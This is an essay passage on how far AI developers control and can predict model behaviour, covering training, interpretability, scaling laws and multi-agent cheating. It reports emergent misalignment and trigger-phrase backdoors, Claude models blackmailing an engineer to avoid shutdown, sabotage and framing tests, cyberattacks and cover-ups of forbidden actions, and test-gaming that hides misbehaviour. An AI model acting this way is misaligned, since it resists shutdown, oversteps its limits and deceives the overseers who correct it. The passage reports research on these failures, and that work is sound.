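Many researchers accept a weaker form of the second step. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, note that even if makers specify the right objective, a model may learn a different one that was only correlated with it during training. But this doesn't mean that makers have no influence over which objective the model learns.

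The fourth step is also disputed. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment, which means getting an AI to act as people intend, has turned out easier than expected. He says models learn a good understanding of human values from their training text, and developers can fail many times and correct their mistakes. David Dalrymple, who wants mathematical guarantees for AI, has cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Yudkowsky still fears that developers will run out of time to learn from failures.

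### The case that the makers decide

Calling a model "grown" can hide how many decisions people make. A company chooses the text its model learns from, the structure of the network, the quantity training is meant to reduce and every later round of correction. If it dislikes the result, it can change any of these and train again. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It was improving its training data and exercises to better align its models, and checking important new algorithms for safety before using them.

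Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI's builders and the societies that govern it will largely determine how dangerous it turns out to be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. But Mowshowitz accepts that developers could make the risks much worse by doing their work badly. Later in his speech, Olah also speaks of "what character we choose" for a model.

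Engineers also let machines work out the details of products that nobody calls grown. The designers of a computer chip describe what it should do, and software works out where to put billions of transistors. The designers can then check the layout against their description. The makers of a language model have no complete description to check against, because nobody can write down what would count as a good answer to every possible question, much as von Neumann couldn't say exactly what people recognise as a triangle. The makers supply examples and scores instead, and the model has to generalise from these to cases they don't cover.

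### What each stage of training specifies

How much the makers settle in advance differs from stage to stage:

| Stage | What the makers specify | What the process settles |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number and arrangement of simulated neurons | What each neuron comes to do |
| Pretraining | The text, and a penalty for poor guesses at the next word | The value of every weight, and so the facts, skills and habits the model picks up |
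| Feedback training | The tasks, and a way to score answers | Which features of high-scoring answers the model adopts, and where else it uses them |
| Written principles | The wording | How a model applies the wording to a particular case |

Pretraining repeats one simple exercise an enormous number of times. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT’s goblin problem* quotes an example from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in which the model has to complete "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Suppose that the text continues with "right", and that the model considers only three words. It gives each word a score *s* and turns the scores into probabilities. The penalty, or loss, depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the correct word:

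```
p(word) = e^s(word) / (sum of e^s over all the words)
loss    = -ln p(correct word)
```

The loss falls fastest if the score of the correct word rises in proportion to 1 − *p* and the score of every other word falls in proportion to its own *p*. One step, with invented starting probabilities and a very large step size of 1, looks like this:

| Word | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
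|---|---|---|---|
| right | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |
| back | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| around | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |

The loss drops from 1.61 to 0.78. In a real model the scores depend on the weights, so the computer works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. The makers chose this rule and can state it exactly, but it contains nothing about grammar, geography or good manners, just as Conway's rules contain nothing about gliders. The model learns these because they help it guess words.

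In feedback training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This lets the makers specify what they want more directly, but the scoring system can also reward something they never thought about.

ChatGPT used to offer a "nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained by rewarding answers in that style. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that in 76.2 per cent of the datasets investigators examined, answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins tended to receive a higher reward. Responses using the nerdy personality made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate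 in its other responses. The habit had also spread to answers that didn't use the personality. OpenAI explained that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially if the model's own writing becomes training material.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describes how OpenAI dropped the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company added a written instruction to its coding tool not to mention goblins or pigeons unless they were relevant. Nobody at OpenAI had decided that ChatGPT should talk about goblins, but the habit came from a reward that OpenAI had chosen and that its engineers could find and remove. They were lucky that the habit was so conspicuous, because a reward that made the model slightly too agreeable would have been much harder to notice.

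Written principles look like the most direct form of design control, because the makers choose every word. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar Model Spec. But somebody still has to judge whether an answer follows the rules, and developers often give that job to another model. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently such judges apply a rule. In one case, an assistant recommended melatonin for a 10-year-old without suggesting a visit to a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

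Judges that contradicted themselves in this way were almost always more lenient with the longer list. Every model that Liao and colleagues tested became less consistent as the list grew. Clearer rules and extra training for the judge helped, but telling judges to reason in a structured way did not reliably help. Makers can therefore narrow the gap between the wording of the rules and how judges apply them, but they have to measure that gap first.

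Chance also affects the result. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small open model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model was asked to set its own reward from 0 to 9, and half of the runs used a different wording for this request. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the versions identified themselves as anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China, and one had learned to rate its own work "a full Band 10/10". This was a toy project, and no company would leave the reward so open in a commercial product. The variety suggests that the makers' choice of reward normally determines much of how a model turns out.

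### Reading a model after training

Even if the makers didn't choose the weights, they might be able to find out afterwards what the weights do. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares language models with steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained how they worked. The comparison is only half right, because the engines' builders had shaped every piston and valve and knew what each was for. Researchers have to discover what the parts of a trained network are for, which is the aim of the field called interpretability.

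According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers hoped to find one neuron for each concept in a model but soon gave up on that idea. In 2023 they had some success in matching concepts with combinations of neurons in very small models. By 2025 the method was failing on real models, and different teams were producing different maps of the same model.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire revived the original hope in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction is a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that in an open model called Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He argues that many neurons seem muddled only because their jobs have branched out. For example, a neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it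 yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In a 2023 OpenAI project, he had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a better comparison, which still shows a very large improvement. When Cammarata returned to the model behind the 1.7 per cent, he found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons.

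Understanding each neuron separately may not be enough. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the newspaper that a harmless-looking neuron could form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with another. This is the problem of emergence again, inside a single model. There are also many neurons to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each word, or piece of a word, to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. In one family of models, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest.

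Partial knowledge is already useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, steered models using individual neurons about as well as methods that need special training. They also examined models that other researchers trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it. A maker who checked only the models' test answers could have believed it was gone.

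Leading teams now investigate specific problems in their models before they understand the models completely. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to explain neural networks fully, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular bad behaviour. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, refine one of the team's tools, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Makers who work this way learn why a model behaves as it does more by examining it than by consulting a design.

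### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, is the best-known experiment on unplanned side effects. The team took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original model gave no such answers.

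Several control conditions helped to show which part of the training was responsible:

| Further training | Misaligned answers to the selected questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | About 20% |
| Secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase is present | Common with the phrase, almost none without it |

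The security class is the most informative control because the assistant wrote the same kind of flawed code and only the reason for it changed, so bad code alone can't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a trusting user faulty code. The trigger phrase is more worrying for anyone who tests models, because a tester who didn't know it would have found almost nothing wrong.

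In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect without using code. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The same year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the models and found a pattern of activity linked to morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to realign it.

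These findings suggest that the model already contained the bad character, along with many others, and that the narrow training brought it out. Consistent with this, Shone and Dunlap found that further training reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They also showed that comparing each neuron before and after the training helps auditors find hidden behaviour. The word "emergent" is looser here than in Bedau's definition and mostly means that nobody planned the result.

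### Training a model on reasons

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, makers might also use it to spread good behaviour. Anthropic needed a way to do so because its Claude 4 models sometimes seriously misbehaved in tests with fictional scenarios. In one test, some models tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut them down, after learning from company emails that he was having an affair.

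Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that this behaviour came from a gap in Anthropic's safety training. The training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model act on its own with tools such as email. The model seems to have treated this unfamiliar setting as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

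The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often, on average, it misbehaved in three kinds of test, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training material | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the AI does no wrong | 30 million | 15% |
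| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Surprisingly, the thousands of examples of correct behaviour in the second row made little difference, though the situations were very similar. Examples that also gave good reasons worked much better. The advice in the last row worked as well with a small fraction of the material, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma, and the AI had no tools and only gave an opinion.

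A low rate of misbehaviour on a test means little if the model has only learned to deal with that test, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and it hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Training on the test can therefore leave the makers worse informed, because it removes the signs of misbehaviour they were looking for.

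In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though none of the stories was designed to address blackmail. The benefit lasted through later feedback training. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, though the model never needed the tools.

It is less certain that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Training on the unrevised advice gave a misalignment rate of 19 per cent, hardly better than no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the reasoning, but it could also have improved the answers in other ways. Oddly, good answers had more effect when they came after an instruction to be ruthless in the training data. As with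 the code for a security class, what a model learns from an answer depends on the request that came before it.

Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating. Their evidence comes mostly from one company's smaller and older models. It is still good evidence that makers can influence a model's behaviour in situations very unlike the training material.

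### What kind of control the makers have

Seven months later, Lindsey, who worked at the same company, was less encouraging. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Recent unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems included cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

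The two accounts don't contradict each other. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over, while the most obvious kind does not. But Anthropic had been using the better methods in its commercial models since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's verdict means that those methods didn't solve the problem.

The evidence shows that training has unplanned side effects but also lets makers partly steer a model. Both happen because a model applies what it learns beyond its training examples. The makers choose the examples, but they can't yet reliably predict how broadly the model will apply them. Training one model on a few thousand pieces of bad code affected what it said about the future of humanity, while training another on 10,000 examples of refusing to do wrong barely changed what it did in a situation very similar to those examples.

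This is mainly a limit on design control. Makers have almost complete control over the architecture, the data and the training rule, and some influence over a model's general character. They have much less control over what it does in a particular unfamiliar case. As in Dupuy's account, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic started a process and were surprised by the results, but they treated the surprises as faults and looked for the cause.

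A model's makers partly make up for their limited control over its design by measuring and correcting it. Regulation works the same way, but here much of the work happens before anyone uses the product. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that nobody can test a model in every possible situation. The company therefore tracks signs of misbehaviour during feedback training and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the training. As with the overheated vat, correction works less well when it is delayed. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins only after it had begun training the next model.

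Researchers are trying to make the corrections less dependent on trial and error. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to calculate which pressures in feedback training make a trait more common. Most arguments about this have so far been qualitative. Anthropic has also used AI agents to try to repair ten alignment failures and calls the results early positive signals. It did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

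This evidence does not settle whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. The experiments support the first step of their argument, since even the successful methods came from trying many versions and keeping what worked. But the experiments also count against the claim that makers have no influence over a model's eventual aims. So far, however, makers have repaired only models they could still examine and retrain after misbehavior, and Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a model that would prevent this.

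## Can emergent behaviour be predicted?

Developers who can't decide a model's behaviour in advance still want to predict it, especially if they might not get a second chance to correct it. Two ideas from the theory of computation, computational irreducibility and Rice's theorem, set real limits on this. People who think prediction is hopeless often cite them, but neither shows that a particular AI model is unpredictable.

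### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has been puzzling over a tiny system called rule 30 since the early 1980s. Like the Game of Life, it is a cellular automaton, in which all the cells change together by a fixed rule, but it has only a single row of cells, each black or white. A cell will be black at the next step if exactly one of these statements is true now:

- The cell to its left is black.
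- The cell itself or the cell to its right is black, or both are.

Here are the first four steps from a single black cell (# is black):

```
step 0   . . . . # . . . .
step 1   . . . # # # . . .
step 2   . . # # . . # . .
step 3   . # # . # # # # .
step 4   # # . . # . . . #
```

In Rule 30, the middle cell starts black, black, white, black, black and continues with no known pattern. The obvious way to find its colour at step *n* is to run the rule for *n* steps, which takes about *n*² cell updates. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this sequence, whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether the colour at step *n* can be found much more quickly. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) leaves all three open, but shows that a finite-state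 machine that reads the binary digits of *n*, last digit first, and outputs the colour would need at least 8,191 states.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than the process itself takes. Bedau's weak emergence is nearly the same idea. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), Wolfram expected irreducibility to be common because a short cut works only if the forecaster can do more sophisticated computations than the system. Some very simple systems, including the Game of Life, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no computer has that advantage over them. Irreducibility is still a conjecture for rule 30 and for most natural systems. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) was still an attempt to find a robust formal definition of it.

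Even if rule 30 is irreducible, people can predict a good deal about it. In the first billion steps, the middle cell was black 500,025,038 times and white 499,974,962 times. Someone who can't predict the cell's colour at a particular later step can still be confident that it will be black in about half of the next million steps.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for regularities of this sort in all 256 automata of the same type. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some detail, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random, but three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row at the step before. Every long black stretch therefore loses one cell at each end per step, and no new ones can form.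 This makes it possible to predict, without running the automaton, that a stretch of 3,000 black cells will be 1,000 cells long after 1,000 steps.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 automata. One of these was rule 110, which can carry out any computation and is therefore irreducible. Its simplest coarse description allows only a modest prediction, that the sequence white, black, white, black, white can be present at the start but will never appear later. That guarantee would still be very useful to an engineer if the sequence stood for something dangerous.

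Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't coarse-grain 16 of the automata, including Rule 30, and didn't know whether this was due to limited computing power or a deeper obstacle. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every automaton has a coarser description at a large enough scale, though that description may not cover anything people want to know.

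### Rice's theorem

In 1951 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a certain kind of behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send an email. Suppose a company sold a checker that could. A customer has a program P that does a long calculation and sends no emails. The customer writes a second program that runs P and then, if P finishes, sends an email. The checker's verdict on the second program would reveal whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so the company's checker can't work for every program either. The same argument rules out a universal checker for leaking passwords or insulting the user.

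In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that no test can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They add that engineers can still build models from operations already proved safe, and they want every AI to be designed so that it is guaranteed to stop after a finite number of steps.

The theorem still allows other kinds of checking. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only what a program does, so a checker can settle questions about the program's description, such as how many states it has. A checker can also classify many programs correctly and return "don't know" for the rest.

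Rice's theorem also assumes programs with no limit on time or memory. A language model always stops if its prompts and answers are limited in length, so a tester could in principle try every prompt, but in practice there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a matching result. Checking an alignment property over all inputs is "NP-hard" for simple feed-forward networks, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Such checking is impossible in general for systems that can run any program, and an AI agent with a computer and no deadline is close to being one. But according to the paper, some restricted systems and properties may be easy to check. A developer only needs a method that works for the model it is about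 to sell, not for every conceivable AI.

Wolfram is more pessimistic about AI. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that developers face a trade-off, because a system whose behaviour they can guarantee in advance has to be reducible and so can't use the full power of computation. He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those were the stones. He bases his argument on experiments with very small models, and he allows for "pockets of computational reducibility". One of his examples, the smooth curve that often appears when developers plot a large model's training progress, has turned out to be the most predictable thing about large models.

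### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, the penalty for poor guesses at the next word, falls in a regular way as developers use a larger model, more text or more computation. These regularities are called scaling laws. For the amount of computation *C*, the simplest version is:

```
loss = a × C^(-b)
```

Developers train several small models, work out *a* and *b* from the results, and use the formula to forecast the loss of a much larger one. If *b* is 0.05, close to the value Kaplan's team found, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation.

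Developers can make the forecast without knowing what any single neuron will do, but they can't use it to predict whether the finished model will be able to add, write working code or give sound medical advice.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. By their definition, nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The largest model was about 13 times the size of the next largest, so the improvement may look sudden partly because there are no results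 in between.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent of one another, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
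|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises steadily. In the last column, the model seems to learn very little as *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then improves enormously from 0.8 to 0.99. The model in the top row would most likely score zero on a 100-question test, although it gets half of the tokens right.

This explains jumps on tasks with long answers and all-or-nothing scoring, such as arithmetic, and a developer who had measured *p* in small models might have predicted the jump. The jump still matters, because people who need a correct sum have no use for a model that is right 11 per cent of the time, however close its wrong answers are. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a model that has learned to carry digits will tend to get several of them right together.

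Schaeffer and his colleagues had a related explanation for multiple-choice questions, where the calculation doesn't apply because the answer is a single letter. A model may gradually give the correct letter more probability. Its score changes only when that letter overtakes the others, whereas a smoother score would show the gradual progress.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) points to a study in which Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss rather than their size. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a particular level, even when the researchers used smooth scores. Developers whose small models all have a loss above that level therefore have no trend in the scores from which to predict how a larger model will perform.

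Some networks also improve suddenly during training. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI described small networks that memorised their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, the networks began to get nearly all the new examples right. The researchers called this "grokking". In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned a kind of clock arithmetic in this way. Measurements inside the network showed that it had been gradually building a general method for some time before its scores on new examples improved.

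### Two views of what is emerging

Krakauer and his co-authors think this debate uses the wrong idea of emergence. In physics, an emergent property comes with a new, coarser description of a system that predicts what the system will do without the fine detail. An engineer can describe flowing water by its pressure and density and ignore the position of every molecule. A property can be emergent in this sense without appearing suddenly. Wei's team had defined emergent abilities by people's failure to predict them, but Krakauer and his co-authors think emergence makes prediction practical, because without it people would need quantum mechanics to build a bridge.

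They also argue that test scores alone can't show emergence in a language model. In a gas, simple parts following simple rules produce complicated behaviour. Brains, economies and language models, by contrast, take in complicated information from their surroundings, and training adjusts every part separately. Training may therefore have built a new ability piece by piece, much as a programmer would. To show that the ability is emergent, researchers have to find the coarser description inside the network.

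Krakauer and colleagues' best-known candidate for emergence is a network that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It seemed to form an internal picture of the board. But another study concluded that the picture was more like a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. They call the evidence for emergent abilities provocative but incomplete.

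Emergent intelligence, in their view, goes further and means using coarse descriptions to solve a wide range of problems with little effort, often by analogy. Physicists, for example, use the same inverse-square law for gravity, electric forces and sound. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its procedures to a new kind of problem, so nobody calls it intelligent. Krakauer and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models had at best shown emergent abilities, not emergent intelligence. Models have become much more capable since then, but better scores can't settle the question, because the argument concerns how economically a model reaches its answers. For the same reason, the argument gives people little reason to worry less about what models can do.

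People predict one another fairly well by thinking about beliefs and desires, which Krakauer and colleagues count as a successful coarse description of the brain. If a similar description works for AI models, developers could use it to forecast their behaviour. Emergent misalignment hints that one might, because the description "the sort of assistant that would deceive a user" fits much of what the affected models did.

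Havlík thinks that network abilities are emergent whether or not anyone finds a coarser description. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but nobody can work out from this what the network will be able to do. He extends Bedau's idea to training and suggests that training a network may be the only way to discover which abilities it will acquire. He also has a good objection to Wei's definition. If companies had built only large models, those models would still have had the same abilities, but nobody would have seen that small models lacked them.

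Havlík is right that a model's abilities are emergent by the plain definition of emergence. A clock's ability to tell the time is emergent in the same sense, because none of its gears has that ability, yet clockmakers can predict it very well. Havlík therefore needs a separate argument that networks are unpredictable, and he bases it on chaos theory. He cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth had as much effect as starting with new random weights.

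Nobody can forecast a model's individual weights, but its loss comes out close to developers' forecasts even though training starts from random weights. Starting again from different random weights evidently makes little difference to the loss, so a tiny change that leads to equally different final weights must make little difference too. Similarly, climate scientists can't say whether it will rain on a particular day in ten years' time, but they can say that July will be warmer than January.

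Havlík also disagrees with Sheng Lu and colleagues, who attribute most supposedly emergent abilities to large models' skill at using examples in the prompt. He replies that a prompt is part of the working system, so the ability still belongs to the whole. Whether or not he is right, the finding is useful to forecasters, because a tester who adds a few worked examples to the prompt may discover an ability that the question alone would have missed.

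### How accurate the forecasts are

Loss is easy to forecast but poorly predicts which of two models is better at difficult work. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this ranking with the models' scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

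They then gave each model solutions written by stronger ones, including some that reached a wrong answer, and measured how well the weaker model predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign the right steps a high probability, so this measure can show progress while the test score is still zero. Rankings based on a combination of such measures had a correlation of 0.81 with the test scores.

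Besides ranking finished models, Patel and colleagues used their measures to make forecasts. With very small models, they could tell which of 25 collections of training text would produce the better large model, using about one ten-thousandth of the computation that direct testing needed. They also forecast test scores later in a training run, after up to 18 times as much computation, with roughly half the error of other methods. That is a large improvement, though OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a much larger increase in computation, a factor of 10,000.

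Other forecasts of test scores vary greatly in accuracy. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues trained a series of small models with 1 per cent of the computing power used for two larger ones, and forecast the larger models' scores on four multiple-choice tests to within 2 percentage points. But Patel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Lourie and others that only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extend reliably to larger models. Trends can also reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4, which did very well.

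Forecasters do much worse without results from smaller models. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether AI models could predict scores from a written description of the test. The best model, GPT-5, was off by an average of 14.8 points on tests published in 2025, so for a true score of 60, a typical prediction would be about 45 or 75. The models were better at predicting which of two scores would be higher.

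In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), AI models tried to forecast the rest of a training run from its early part. None of the forecasters consistently beat the assumption that the score would stay where it was. The AI models were also too optimistic. When progress had stalled, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted a noticeable improvement 81 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a program designed to extend score curves. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol more information about the run increased its error by 27 per cent.

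Particular behaviours are the hardest to forecast. OpenAI had no trend line that it could have used to predict that ChatGPT would develop a habit of mentioning goblins. But developers who already know what behaviour to look for can estimate how often it will happen. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured how likely each of a set of test prompts was to produce a harmful answer. They tracked how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added prompts, then extrapolated to the much larger number of prompts a model would receive in use.

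Such estimates matter because ordinary testing easily misses rare failures, as it does with self-driving cars. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will still occur about 1,000 times in a service that gives a billion. But Jones and his colleagues could forecast only behaviours that somebody had thought to test for.

### Limits of the system and limits of knowledge

Some of these failures probably do come from the nature of the system. Nobody is likely to find a general way to predict the exact words a large model will write in reply to a new prompt without running it. This matters less than it may seem, because the developer can run the finished model and read the answer within seconds.

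Forecasting which abilities a larger model will have seems to be difficult mostly because researchers don't know enough. Patel and colleagues reduced the error by measuring something different, and Nanda's team found early signs of a change that had looked sudden. Neither could have done so if the change had been irreducible in every respect. Researchers still have no theory that predicts the loss at which a given ability will appear, and for some abilities there may not be a simple one. But nobody has shown that such a theory is impossible.

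Forecasting how a model will behave in the world is a different problem, because its behaviour depends partly on things outside the model. As Kauffman argued about products, nobody can list all the uses that people will find for it. If von Neumann's conjecture about very complicated objects applies here, there may also be no short description of good behaviour to check a forecast against. Even perfect knowledge of the weights would not provide such a list or description.

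Running the Game of Life to see what happens takes almost no time or money, but training a leading AI model takes months and is very expensive. Before training, developers can forecast the model's loss and, if they have good results from smaller models, can often roughly forecast its benchmark scores. They usually discover its unexpected behaviour only after training it, and sometimes only after millions of people have started to use it.

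## What changes when many AI agents interact?

Developers usually forecast and test one model at a time, but companies increasingly run AI agents in groups. An AI agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. Agents in a group can read one another's messages and build on one another's work. Anthropic thinks exchanges between agents could outnumber those that involve people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

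### A model of copying

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) explained in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* why someone who knows every member of a crowd may still misjudge what the crowd will do. He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group that must join before that person will.

The same idea applies to cheating. Suppose each of 100 agents has a threshold, the number of other agents that must cheat on a task before it will too. In group A the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3, up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 cheats first, which sets off the agent with threshold 1, then the agent with threshold 2, until all 100 have cheated. Group B is the same except that the agent with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The agent with threshold 0 cheats, but no others follow.

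| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average threshold | 49.5 | 49.51 |
| Agents that cheat when alone | 1 | 1 |
| Agents that cheat in the group | 100 | 1 |

Testing each agent alone would reveal no difference between the groups, because such a test shows only whether the agent's threshold is zero.

Agents in a group are often copies of one model, so their thresholds may be nearly the same. Suppose each copy cheats 1 per cent of the time on its own, and almost always after seeing another copy do it. If 16 copies start work independently and then see one another's results, the chance that at least one starts the cheating is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 per cent. With 256 copies it is about 92 per cent. Testers seldom know the thresholds, but anyone who did could calculate these outcomes, so they aren't weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense.

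### The Hugging Face episode

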